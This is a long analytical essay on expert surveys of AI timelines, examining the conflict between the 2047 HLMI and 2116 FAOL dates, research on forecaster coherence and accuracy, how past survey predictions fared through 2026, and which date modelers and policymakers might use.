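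The pattern of the 20 dates would be more informative than their average. If 19 of them fell between 20 and 35 years away, FAOL would look like an outlier, and 2047 would be a reasonable summary of what researchers think. An even spread from 20 to 100 years would support the critics, because whoever wrote the question could get almost any date by changing the wording. If the dates formed two groups depending on whether the wording mentioned jobs, averaging across the groups would make little sense.

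To learn whether the errors center on the truth, the researchers would also have to use each style of wording to ask about milestones expected within a few years, then wait to see whether each style produced dates that were too early or too late.

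## Whether inconsistent forecasters are also inaccurate

Psychologists have measured consistency and accuracy in the same people and found that the connection between them depends heavily on the kind of question. People who contradict themselves about a subject often don't know much about it, but the connection is too weak to support the conclusion critics of the surveys tend to draw, that conflicting answers are uninformative.

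### Coherent and wrong, incoherent and useful

Suppose three people forecast many pairs of milestones. In each pair, reaching the harder milestone implies reaching the easier one. By the deadline, both milestones have arrived in half of the pairs and neither has in the rest. The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the milestone arrived and 0 if it didn't. The penalty for a pair is the sum of its two scores, so lower is better.

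| Forecaster | Harder and easier milestone, in pairs that arrive | Harder and easier milestone, in pairs that don't | Coherent? | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | Yes | 0.50 |
| Ben | 10%, 10% | 90%, 90% | Yes | 1.62 |
| Carla | 80%, 70% | 30%, 20% | No | 0.13 |

Carla contradicts herself on every pair, because she always gives the harder milestone the higher probability. She is still by far the best forecaster of the three. Ann's answers are perfectly coherent but contain no information, and Ben's are less accurate than a coin toss.

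A critic can reply that real people who contradict themselves are rarely like Carla. That claim is about people, so testing it requires experiments. But arithmetic alone is enough to show one disadvantage of incoherence.

### The guaranteed cost

Bruno de Finetti proved that every incoherent set of probabilities has a coherent replacement with a lower Brier penalty, however events turn out. No coherent set has such a replacement. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, extended the result to every continuous scoring rule that is "proper," meaning that forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they state what they believe. Philosophers who write about accuracy conclude from this result that incoherent beliefs are objectionable, according to *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (2020).

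With two milestones the proof takes one line. Let m be the average of the two stated probabilities and d half the difference between them, and replace both answers with m. Write x for the outcome of the harder milestone and y for the outcome of the easier one. Then

old penalty − new penalty = 2d² + 2d(y − x).

Suppose a forecaster thinks a harder milestone is more likely to arrive by a given date than an easier one that it depends on. Replacing both probabilities with their average always makes the forecast more accurate. To measure this, score each milestone 1 if it arrives by the date and 0 if it doesn't, and add up the squared differences between the probabilities and the scores. If the two probabilities differ by 2d, averaging them lowers this penalty by 2d² when both milestones arrive or neither does, and by 2d² + 2d when only the easier one arrives. The harder milestone can't arrive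 without the easier one, so the penalty always falls by at least 2d².

In the 2023 survey, the mean probabilities in the fixed-years format were 54.6% for HLMI within 40 years and 24.7% for FAOL within 50 years. If we treat these as one person's forecast, and accept that HLMI implies FAOL, the replacement for both is their average, 39.65%.

| What happens | Penalty for 54.6% and 24.7% | Penalty for 39.65% twice |
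|---|---|---|
| Both arrive in time | 0.773 | 0.728 |
| Only FAOL arrives in time | 0.865 | 0.521 |
| Neither arrives in time | 0.359 | 0.314 |

The guaranteed improvement in accuracy is only 0.045. Whether machines reach both milestones in time makes a difference of about 0.41, roughly nine times as much, and we can't tell from coherence whether they will. So the conflict alone proves only a small amount of inaccuracy.

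The theorem also doesn't justify keeping the date you prefer and discarding the other. Using 54.6% for both milestones lowers the penalty to 0.412 if both arrive but raises it to 0.596 if neither does. If we give both milestones the same probability, only figures between about 38% and 42% beat the original answers in every case, though that doesn't make 40% correct. Someone who knew why the answers conflict might do much better by choosing one of them, but the justification would come from that knowledge, not the theorem.

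### Are accurate people more coherent?

The early experiments found no connection between incoherence and inaccuracy. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, review two of them. In a 1994 study of judgments about snooker, people who rated themselves as experts were more coherent than novices when judging the chance that at least one of two events would happen. But a person's incoherence didn't predict their calibration (whether, for example, about 70% of the things they called 70% likely happened). A 1988 forecasting study also found no significant correlation between incoherence and calibration.

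Wright and colleagues compare coherence to the reliability of a ruler. A meter stick that is really 99 centimeters long gives the same wrong answer every time, while an elastic one can't be right consistently. On this view, incoherence should rule out good calibration even though coherence doesn't guarantee it, so it is odd that the experiments found no such link. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) attribute this result to samples that were too small and to a measure of coherence that, unlike the measure of accuracy, let violations in opposite directions cancel out.

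A larger comparison did find a connection between coherence and accuracy. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) gave reasoning problems to superforecasters, ordinary participants in the same geopolitical forecasting tournaments, and undergraduates, with about 340 people in each of two surveys. On a problem about interpreting an HIV test, 78% of superforecasters gave the answer that the rules of probability require, compared with 49% of ordinary forecasters and 44% of undergraduates. A combined score for coherence and two related skills correlated with superforecaster status at 0.46 in one survey and 0.60 in the other.

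Yet on three of the five probability problems, most superforecasters got the answer wrong. Some of the most accurate known forecasters therefore fail textbook tests of coherence. Accuracy was also not the only difference between the groups, since the superforecasters had worked in teams and the ordinary forecasters had worked alone without training.

The tournament questions covered events within a few months, such as a United Nations vote. Over longer periods the advantage may fade. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall on questions that resolved within three years. The institute didn't measure the experts' coherence, so this is only weak evidence that superforecasters' better grasp of probability matters less over that period.

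Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025), in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, developed a short questionnaire on how well people understand and apply the rules of probability. Another test, *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, takes an hour and explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy. A survey team could give such a test to AI researchers and see whether the high scorers expect different dates from the rest. But researchers can validate a test only on events that have already happened, so no one has validated a test on forecasts made decades ahead.

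### Giving coherent people more weight

Other experiments test whether a group's answer improves when its more coherent members count for more. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) adjusted each person's answers to make them coherent, then gave more weight to people whose answers had needed less adjustment. This improved on a plain average by up to 30%. Their data included 58 psychology students who judged four linked statements on each of 60 topics. On the moon landing, for example, the students gave the probability that Neil Armstrong was the first man to walk on the moon, that he wasn't, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that it was one of the two.

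Collins and colleagues reanalyzed the students' answers and found that the weighting alone cut the average error by up to 21.4%. It worked better when the linked statements were separated by every other topic than when they came one after another. Coherence is better evidence of knowledge when it is hard to fake. Someone who doesn't know that it was Armstrong can still make the numbers add up if the statements appear together, but will struggle to do so 60 questions later, while someone who knows will give coherent answers in either case.

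People's coherence on a topic mainly indicates their accuracy on that same topic. When Collins and colleagues weighted each student by their coherence on the other 59 topics, the gains in accuracy were small and unreliable. Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*, also found that coherence weights helped less on unrelated questions.

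In a second set of data, 2,858 people worked out probabilities about two species of turtle from statistics the experimenters supplied. The weighting cut the error by up to 38%, which is unsurprising because people reached the correct answers by following the rules of probability. Four participants answered 50% to every question, which made their answers perfectly coherent but still off by about 25 percentage points on average.

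AI timelines don't resemble either task. Nobody knows when HLMI will arrive in the way some people know about Armstrong, and nobody can calculate the date from supplied figures. Election forecasts are a little closer to AI timelines. In *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2011) used nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election from some 16,000 people, and found that weighting people by signs of credibility made the combined forecasts significantly more accurate. However, polls and past elections give people much more to work with than they have for full automation.

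### Fifty intelligence analysts

The experiment most relevant to the surveys is probably one in which the weighting failed. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) gave 50 British analysts an invented case about a detainee who belonged to one of four tribes. The analysts saw how common each tribe was and how often its members had each of 12 characteristics, then estimated the probability that the detainee belonged to each tribe.

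The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but their sum averaged 154% among analysts who used their own methods and 177% among those who used a standard intelligence technique for comparing hypotheses. The same analysts' probabilities that the detainee came from a friendly tribe or a hostile one added up to about 100%. Their answers became far less coherent when they were asked about four specific possibilities instead of two broad ones. This unpacking effect could also have made FAOL seem further away, and it means that incoherence isn't always a sign of a bad forecaster.

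Adjusting the tribe probabilities to add up to 100% cut the average error from 23 percentage points to 15, and averaging the probabilities from all 50 analysts cut it to 9. Giving more weight to coherent analysts produced a slightly worse result than weighting all analysts equally.

Adjusting random answers cut their average error from 33 points to 21, about the same proportion as for the analysts' real answers, and averaging random answers helped about as much as averaging the real ones. So most of the analysts' improvement came from removing impossible or extreme answers, and would have happened even if they had known nothing.

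Individual analysts gave incoherent probabilities and were poor at ranking the four tribes from most to least likely, with an average correlation below 0.3 with the correct order. But as Mandel and colleagues averaged more analysts, the combined ranking steadily improved, which never happened when they averaged more random answers. The analysts' combined judgment therefore contained information, which is direct evidence against treating incoherent forecasts as uninformative. That information was more about the order of the possibilities than their exact probabilities. The counterpart for AI would be to trust the order in which researchers expect milestones more than the years they give.

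The connection appears stronger among AI forecasters. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) proposed scoring them on consistency because outcomes take too long to arrive. For instance, an AI that gives each main US party a 60% chance of winning the presidency would lose money whoever won if it bet at those odds. FutureSearch, which tests such systems, found a rank correlation of 0.85 between consistency and accuracy among nine of them. But the sample is small, and the systems run on models of very different ability, with more capable models presumably scoring higher on both measures. AI researchers who publish at the same conferences probably differ less in ability.

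### When the same experts answer nested questions

The ESPAI reversal is between two random groups, so it can't show which respondents would have contradicted themselves. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a survey that asked each AI expert about a series of milestones, each including the one before. The 164 people who completed it were recruited at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. They said when AI would be able to do 50%, 90% and 99% of the tasks that people are currently paid to do, at least as well as a typical human. They gave two dates for each of the two higher shares, one for many separate systems working collectively ("narrow") and one for a single system ("broad").

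| Share of paid tasks | Type of system | Median years to a 50% chance | Mean years to a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Narrow | 10 | 22.0 |
| 90% | Narrow | 25 | 65.2 |
| 90% | Broad | 32.5 | 60.6 |
| 99% | Narrow | 50 | 78.1 |
| 99% | Broad | 50 | 106.2 |

The medians are all in a possible order. The means have one reversal: they put a single system that does 90% of tasks before the narrow systems, which is impossible because the single system also meets the narrow definition. This reversal may not come from respondents contradicting themselves. Gruetzemacher and colleagues treated answers above 5,000 years as "never" and left them out of the averages, which removed eight people from the broad question and six from the narrow one. Someone who answered 2,000 years for narrow systems and "never" for a broad one is consistent but raises only the narrow mean. In a sample this small,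 one or two such people could reverse the order. AI Impacts keeps its "never" answers, so the ESPAI reversal can't have arisen this way.

Respondents expected machines to be able to do 99% of the tasks people are paid for by 2068, which is close to the 2016 ESPAI date for HLMI (2061) and far from the one for FAOL (2136). Nearly all paid tasks should add up to nearly all jobs, so a date closer to FAOL would be expected. But the last 1% of tasks might be the hardest to automate, the 99% milestone doesn't require machines to be cheaper than people, and 45 of the 164 respondents came from a conference on human-level AI, whose attendees gave earlier dates.

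The orderly medians are doubtful evidence that AI experts have coherent beliefs when asked properly, because the questionnaire's layout made it easy to be consistent. The questions were on three pages in ascending order, with the percentages in plain view, so anyone could see that 99% can't come before 90%. This is like putting all the statements about Armstrong together. The medians show that respondents understood the questions and wanted to be consistent, but people could be consistent without any idea of when AI would reach 99%.

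Another comparison in the same survey is more informative, because few respondents would have checked one answer against the other. They first estimated what share of tasks AI could do at present, in five years and in ten years. The medians were 21.5%, 40% and 60%, and a straight line between the last two reaches 50% at about seven and a half years. On a later page, respondents dated the 50% milestone directly, and the median was ten years. The two results differ by only two and a half years, so the experts seem to have had a fairly stable view of the next decade. The survey has no similar check on the 99% dates.

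### How much the reversal should lower trust

If HLMI implies FAOL, the errors in the two mean answers must add up to at least the 30-point gap between them, so at least one answer must be off by 15 points or more.

ESPAI is an even harder test of coherence than putting linked statements 60 questions apart, because respondents who see only one of two questions can't adjust their answer to match the other. If most AI researchers had known roughly when machines would take over all human work, the two groups would have given similar dates, so the reversal is good evidence that most of them didn't know. Their answers may still be informative, since the intelligence analysts failed an easier test of coherence and still produced a useful ranking.

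Some people in the FAOL group may have given an earlier date for "all occupations" than for an occupation they had just dated. AI Impacts could use its existing data to check whether those people also forecast less accurately on narrower milestones whose predicted dates have since passed. But the questions came one after another, so a respondent could have avoided this inconsistency just by paying attention.

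A better study would survey the same researchers about HLMI and FAOL several weeks apart, without reminding them of their first answer, and include questions about AI whose answers will be known within a year or two. A sample of about 200 people would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 between coherence and short-term accuracy. If there were no correlation, critics would have little reason to treat the reversal as a sign of poor forecasting. If there were a correlation, the survey team could give the coherent researchers more weight and see whether their dates for both milestones fall closer to 2047 or to 2116.

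## How the surveys' dated predictions have turned out

Some of the dates that the surveys predicted for milestones have already passed, and the forecasts' record so far is mixed. It depends a lot on the survey wave, the kind of task and the scoring method. A good record would suggest that researchers know something about AI's future despite the conflict between HLMI and FAOL, while a bad one would suggest that the conflict was a sign of unreliable forecasts.

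These predictions are hard to score because the surveys ask what a top lab could do within a year, whether or not it tries. A demonstration proves that a task is feasible, and probably was some months earlier, but the lack of one proves little because perhaps nobody tried. Graders who wait for a demonstration will therefore miss some tasks that were already feasible, and will sometimes mark a correct prediction as too early.

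### The 2016 forecasts

Alexander graded the 2016 forecasts in June 2023. For each of 32 narrow tasks, he compared the median year respondents gave for a 50% chance with the year, if any, in which AI first did the task. Their dates were too early for six tasks and too late for six. The only thing they had been 90% sure of that hadn't happened was AI beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds. They had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, the year he judged that it could.

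The forecast for the essay milestone looks less accurate if you use the survey's published date of 2026, which was three years too late. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) got that date by combining both question formats. The years he used match the answers in the fixed-probabilities format, which tends to give earlier dates, so the even balance of errors may partly reflect which format he graded.

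A second grading, from early 2023, also found that the respondents had predicted fairly well. Rethink Priorities' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* counts 10 of the 32 tasks as done, and respondents had expected about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21, better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to everything. The score would have been worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to arrive 1.5 times as fast (0.29). Randomly swapping the dates among the tasks gave a score of 0.31, which Rethink Priorities took as slight evidence that respondents knew which areas would progress fastest.

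That last comparison is too easy to beat. Suppose someone had known only that about nine of the 32 tasks would be done, and had given each one a 28% chance. Their score would have been

(10/32) × (1 − 0.28)² + (22/32) × 0.28² ≈ 0.22,

which is almost as good as the respondents' 0.21. Swapping dates does worse than this because it puts high probabilities on the wrong tasks. The 2016 respondents seem to have had a good idea of how many tasks AI would master in six years, but very little idea of which ones. The grader rounded most probabilities down, which could have hidden some skill. But if you draw straight lines between the published answers instead, the score is still about 0.22.

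With only ten successes, individual grades matter too. Rethink Priorities changed its view of two tasks after publication, which moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21. It also counted the history essay as not yet done, while Alexander counted it as done. A commenter had ChatGPT write an essay on whaling and the industrial revolution and sent it to a history teacher, who gave it 5 out of 9. The grader replied that GPT-4 would probably meet the standard.

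### The 2022 forecasts

The 2022 forecasts look much worse. By Alexander's count, AI had done nine of the tasks by June 2023, and the median forecast was too late for all nine. AI had done three of them before the survey opened: winning at poker, sorting unfamiliar images into groups and writing simple Python code. It did the last two in 2021, but respondents expected both in 2025.

But nine out of nine is less damning than it sounds. The earliest median date in 2022 was 2024, so in June 2023 no forecast could yet have turned out too early. Any task that AI had already done was bound to count as an error in the "too late" direction. (One of his tables also counts two more tasks as done, transcribing speech and building a 3D model from video. Including them would make it eleven out of eleven, for the same reason.)

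The probabilities are better evidence. Respondents had given eight of the nine tasks less than a 10% chance of being feasible so soon. If their probabilities were about right, we would expect at most about three successes among 32 tasks with chances that low. There were at least five, even excluding the three tasks that AI had done before the survey.

Respondents also predicted the order poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2. They expected AI to master Angry Birds first, but it still hadn't when he graded the predictions. This fits the 2016 result, where respondents predicted well how many tasks AI would master, but not which ones. If they gave similar waiting times in 2022, as he suspects, their predictions would have done badly as soon as progress sped up.

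### Six milestones as of December 2026

Much more has happened since those gradings, especially in mathematics. The table gives the median dates for six milestones. The bottom three involve physical work or dealing with customers.

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 2027 | 2033 or earlier | Almost certainly reached |
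| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, and come up with them too | 2066 | 2037 | 2045 | Proofs reached, the rest probably feasible |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics without more human input | Not asked | Not asked | 2050 | Reached |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee | About 2022 | 2027 | 2033 or earlier | 2016 date too early, later dates not yet due |
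| Automate truck driving | 2027 | Later than in 2023 | About 2035 | Not yet due |
| Automate retail sales | 2031 | Later than in 2023 | Early to mid-2030s | Not yet due |

Small changes between surveys are weak evidence that opinions changed. For the tasks, the 2016 and 2022 surveys' dates are medians of individual answers, while the 2023 survey's dates come from the averaged curves and include the fixed-years format, which tends to produce later dates. The move from 2037 to 2045 for theorems therefore doesn't show that researchers became more pessimistic.

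In 2016 the median respondent gave AI only a 10% chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a maths contest for undergraduates, by 2031. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (July 2026) reports that two Chinese companies' systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the equivalent contest for school students. AI has since solved problems that no mathematician had solved, while the Putnam's problems have known solutions, so it would be very strange if AI couldn't match the best Putnam entrants.

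The best evidence on publishable theorems comes from October 2026. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model solved or made progress on 372 problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). That looks like routine and autonomous proof, but the milestone in Grace and colleagues' survey also includes generating the theorems, and here people supplied the problems. A top lab could probably get a model to generate the theorems too within a year.

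The open-problem milestone requires AI to solve a long-standing problem, not necessarily a Millennium Prize problem, "without more input from humans." AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, in November 2026, but help alone wouldn't be enough to meet that condition. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) describes an Anthropic model that found the argument settling a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. Anthropic's researchers checked the argument, which is different from helping to find it.

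Grace and colleagues' preprint gave waiting times of 22 years for publishable theorems and 27 years for a long-standing open problem, but both took about three. The waiting time for HLMI fell in between, at 24 years. If respondents had been equally wrong about HLMI, it would be here by now, but machines can't yet do every task better and more cheaply than people. So besides underestimating the overall speed of AI progress, respondents overestimated how hard research mathematics would be compared with everything else.

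The Riemann proof does satisfy LEAP's version of the question, which also counts substantial help from AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of LEAP's experts gave this an 81% chance of happening by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%. It happened 14 years before that deadline, so the more optimistic quarter would get a Brier penalty of about 0.04 and the more pessimistic quarter about 0.49.

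The laundry forecast was wrong in the opposite direction. Respondents in 2016 expected the task to be done within five and a half years, and both gradings in 2023 counted it as not done. Alexander describes the task as folding laundry as well as the best humans, but the survey only required matching the median clothing store employee. That standard includes speed, so a video of a robot slowly folding a shirt wouldn't show that it had been met.

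### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Shorter-range forecasts have been more accurate, though they have also tended to be too low. Epoch AI, the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest jointly reviewed predictions for the end of 2025 by 421 people, whom the AI Digest had recruited mostly through X and its newsletter.

| Measure | Known when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
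| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contest tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
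| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Some of these results partly reflect what people knew when they answered. The FrontierMath forecast looks perfect, but OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24%, while the survey was open. According to *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), that score already beat the median forecast of people who had answered before the announcement, so they had expected less progress in a year than happened within weeks. On Cybench, the organizers told respondents that the best score was 35% because they didn't know that a US government institute had measured 45%.

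The revenue figure was out of date too. Epoch AI estimates that revenue actually started at about $6.4 billion. Even if it had tripled from there, at the high end of what respondents tended to assume, it would have reached only $19.2 billion. So the outdated figure doesn't explain most of the forecasting error.

These people weren't typical AI researchers. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. If even they underestimated cybersecurity skills and revenue, the ESPAI respondents would probably have been further off. However, those who expected HLMI after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected it by then, though the difference could easily be chance. This makes it hard to use the record to choose a date for HLMI, because people with very different dates predicted the next year about equally well.

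LEAP's experts did worse at forecasting scores on a hard coding benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey that closed on December 20, 2025. The median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than forecast.

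A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four best earlier models solved only one each, but together they solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to what AI could already do. A model able to solve 14% of such problems would get five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty, so luck might explain some of the jump. But the institute also found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, and luck is unlikely to explain all of these errors.

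### What the errors mean for HLMI and FAOL

Forecasts of AI progress have therefore been too late more often than too early, at least since 2022. This counts more heavily against the 2116 date for FAOL than against the 2047 date for HLMI. If both groups overestimated the waiting time by a factor of two, the HLMI date would move 12 years earlier, to 2035, and the FAOL date more than 46 years earlier, to about 2070. The factor of two is hypothetical, but it is small compared with the errors in the mathematics forecasts.

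AI's recent progress in coding and mathematics is also a more specific reason to doubt the FAOL date. In 2023, the FAOL group most often picked computer and mathematical jobs as the last to be automated, but AI has since progressed especially fast on the main skills in those jobs. This doesn't show that the occupations will be automated early, because programmers and mathematicians do more than write code and prove theorems. But some respondents probably gave a late date for FAOL because they expected AI to take a long time to master these skills, and that reason now looks weak.

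The argument has a serious limit, which is that both milestones depend on whatever AI finds hardest. If T₁ to Tₙ are the years in which machines master each task, then

T(HLMI) = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ).

Proving theorems decades earlier than predicted makes HLMI arrive sooner only if theorem proving would otherwise have been among the last tasks left to automate. If the last task is physical, success in mathematics might change the date only by helping researchers build better robots. FAOL likewise depends on when the last occupation is automated.

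Progress on physical tasks may well be slower. In 2023, Rethink Priorities judged that AI had progressed faster than respondents expected in text and coding, but more slowly in robotics and game playing. A reader who expects robotics to be the bottleneck could accept every result in mathematics and still think 2047 is too early for HLMI. I would be cautious about this too, because the record on physical tasks is short. Laundry is only one task, and a laundry robot may have been feasible before anyone built one.

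It is also unclear whether people who forecast well over a few years forecast well over decades. Rethink Priorities looked for evidence on this and found none either way. The 2016 survey allows a slightly longer test, because half of its respondents gave the chance that each task would be feasible within ten years, and those ten years ended in the summer of 2026. Anyone with the data could now score these answers and see whether the fixed-years format, which produced later dates, did better or worse than the fixed-probabilities format.

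Neither headline date has arrived, and the earlier one is still 21 years away. The occupation forecasts will give some evidence sooner, starting with truck driving, which the 2016 forecast dates to 2027. The forecasts for retail salespeople should also help test the two answer formats. If machines can do that job by the early 2030s, the 2043 date from the fixed-years format in Adamczewski's analysis will have been about ten years too late.

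## Which date models and policymakers should use

Most people who quote a date from the 2023 survey use 2047, the date for HLMI. Adamczewski checked the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the preprint. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only HLMI and one gave both. This was a quick check on a small sample, but if those six had each chosen between the two dates by coin toss, all six would have chosen HLMI only about one time in 64.

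*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, also uses the HLMI answers for published AI researchers. It compares the years by which five groups give AGI a 25% chance of arriving. The researchers' date, about 2032, is later than those of AI company leaders (2026), Metaculus forecasters (2027) and the forecasting group Samotsvety (about 2029), but well before that of a 2022 panel of superforecasters (2047). If the review had used FAOL, the researchers would have come last, because their averaged FAOL curve doesn't reach even 20% until 2051.

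Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) singles out HLMI among the survey milestones and traces its date from 2061 to 2060 to 2047. It compares these dates with two models of "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact like the Industrial Revolution's. Ajeya Cotra's model has a median of 2052 and Tom Davidson's a median of 2043. Both start from the computation needed to train such a system, and Davidson adds growth in research spending. The survey date is therefore a comparison for these models rather than an input to them.

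Official reports can avoid choosing between dates by describing the disagreement in words. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which a large group of governments backs, says that experts variously support the possibility of slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly says that experts disagree about the extent and timing of advances in specialized fields by 2028–2030. This approach avoids giving a median that could be misquoted, but a finance ministry can't put "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly" into a budget.

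### Using the HLMI date

Continuity with older results is a weaker reason to prefer HLMI than it looks. AI Impacts asked both questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so FAOL has an equally long record. Before 2016, "high-level machine intelligence" meant something else. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had used the name in an earlier survey for a milestone about occupations, which a machine would reach once it could match or beat a typical person in most professions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* confuses the two definitions. It reports 2047 as the HLMI result and attributes the 69-year gap to framing, but quotes the older definition as if the 2023 respondents had seen it. A reader would conclude that researchers expect machines to do most professions by 2047, although AI Impacts did not ask them about that.

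Another reason is that HLMI sounds like AGI, though many definitions of AGI require less. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls HLMI "a very high bar" because it covers every task, not only intellectual ones, and machines have to be both better and cheaper. The Metaculus question that 80,000 Hours cites has four conditions, including some skill with robots, and 80,000 Hours thinks an AI could meet all four and still be unable to do most remote jobs. If respondents took "every task" literally, 2047 is too late a date for AGI in this weaker sense. If they were thinking of short, well-defined pieces of work, as the earlier discussion of the two questions suggested, 2047 may be too early for AGI in a stronger sense. Writing that "researchers expect AGI by 2047" therefore substitutes AGI for HLMI, and the literal definition for what respondents may have had in mind, and it isn't obvious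 that the two errors cancel.

A better argument for HLMI is that Grace and colleagues also asked respondents what would follow if HLMI existed. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run outcome would be extremely bad, a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would do so within thirty. If a model multiplies the chance of a milestone by the chance of its consequences, both numbers must refer to the same milestone, and no such answers about consequences exist for FAOL. This doesn't make 2047 right, but it makes HLMI the natural choice for anyone who wants to use the survey's answers about consequences as well as its dates.

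80,000 Hours prefers "all tasks" for a related reason, because that milestone seems more relevant to when AI might speed up AI research or science in general. But the survey also asked about AI researchers specifically, and the answers were late. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033, and 10% by 2043. People in the FAOL group gave those answers, so whatever made the FAOL date later may have affected these too. 80,000 Hours also points out that AI that helps with research without replacing researchers will probably come sooner. Still, a modeler who cares about automated AI research has a direct question to use, and one who uses the indirect question instead should explain why it is better.

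The remaining evidence is the projection from progress in respondents' own fields. It gives 2042 for a typical field, but HLMI depends on the slowest field, so the projection does not support the HLMI date.

HLMI is at least in line with what other people predicted. Grace and colleagues list several forecasts that rest on judgment and not on an explicit model:

- Metaculus gave a median of 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025.
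- Samotsvety gave 2043.
- Two people who work on AI safety, Cotra and Holden Karnofsky, gave 2040 and 2060.

The 2047 date is well within the range of these forecasts, and 2116 is far outside it. But the forecasts don't all concern the same milestone, and forecasters who read one another's forecasts tend to agree whether or not they are right.

### Using the FAOL date

Almost nobody uses the FAOL date alone, though there is a decent argument for doing so. The FAOL group had to think about several specific jobs before giving a date for all jobs, and the HLMI group did much less of this. An estimate is probably more trustworthy when the people making it have first considered the parts of the task.

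The FAOL definition told respondents to set aside any intrinsic advantage of being human, so jobs such as being a priest shouldn't have delayed the date. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have pictured people keeping a few such jobs after machines are better at everything, which would be a good reason to ignore the FAOL date if the definition had allowed it. It also suggests that respondents weren't thinking carefully, but that applies to both groups, and probably more to the one that had less to think about.

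Three of the explicit models that Grace and colleagues list have medians after 2100, so the 2116 date looks less unusual among models than among other people's judgments. Someone who trusts models more than intuition can't dismiss FAOL just because its date is late. But the models disagree so much that almost any date would be close to some model's median.

The main problem with FAOL is that its 2116 date is extrapolated from sharply divided answers. The group's answers about the next 10 or 20 years need no extrapolation, so a modeler who finds the occupation question more convincing should use those and leave out the 2116 date.

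FAOL dates are not forecasts of unemployment, despite the word "labor" in the name, because respondents were told to ignore adoption. To get from FAOL to unemployment, a labor economist has to add the time that employers and regulators would take, as with HLMI. If respondents had already included some of that time by mistake, the economist would count it twice. Dates for single occupations are more useful for most policies about jobs, since a transport ministry, for example, doesn't need to know when machines will be able to do everything.

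### Pooling the answers

Adamczewski proposes combining the two questions into one forecast. He argues that readers will remember one headline number whatever the survey team does, so giving them two lets them pick whichever suits what they already believe.

He first combines both sets of answers. More people answered the HLMI question, which would give it 69% of the weight, so he resamples the FAOL answers until both sets count equally. Next he fits a flexible curve through each person's three points. Then, for each year, he takes the median of everyone's probabilities, where the survey team would have taken the mean. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103 that it will be feasible to automate all tasks or occupations.

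It is worth comparing these dates with the ones that went into them:

| Forecast | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of the curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of the curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Pooled, median of the curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

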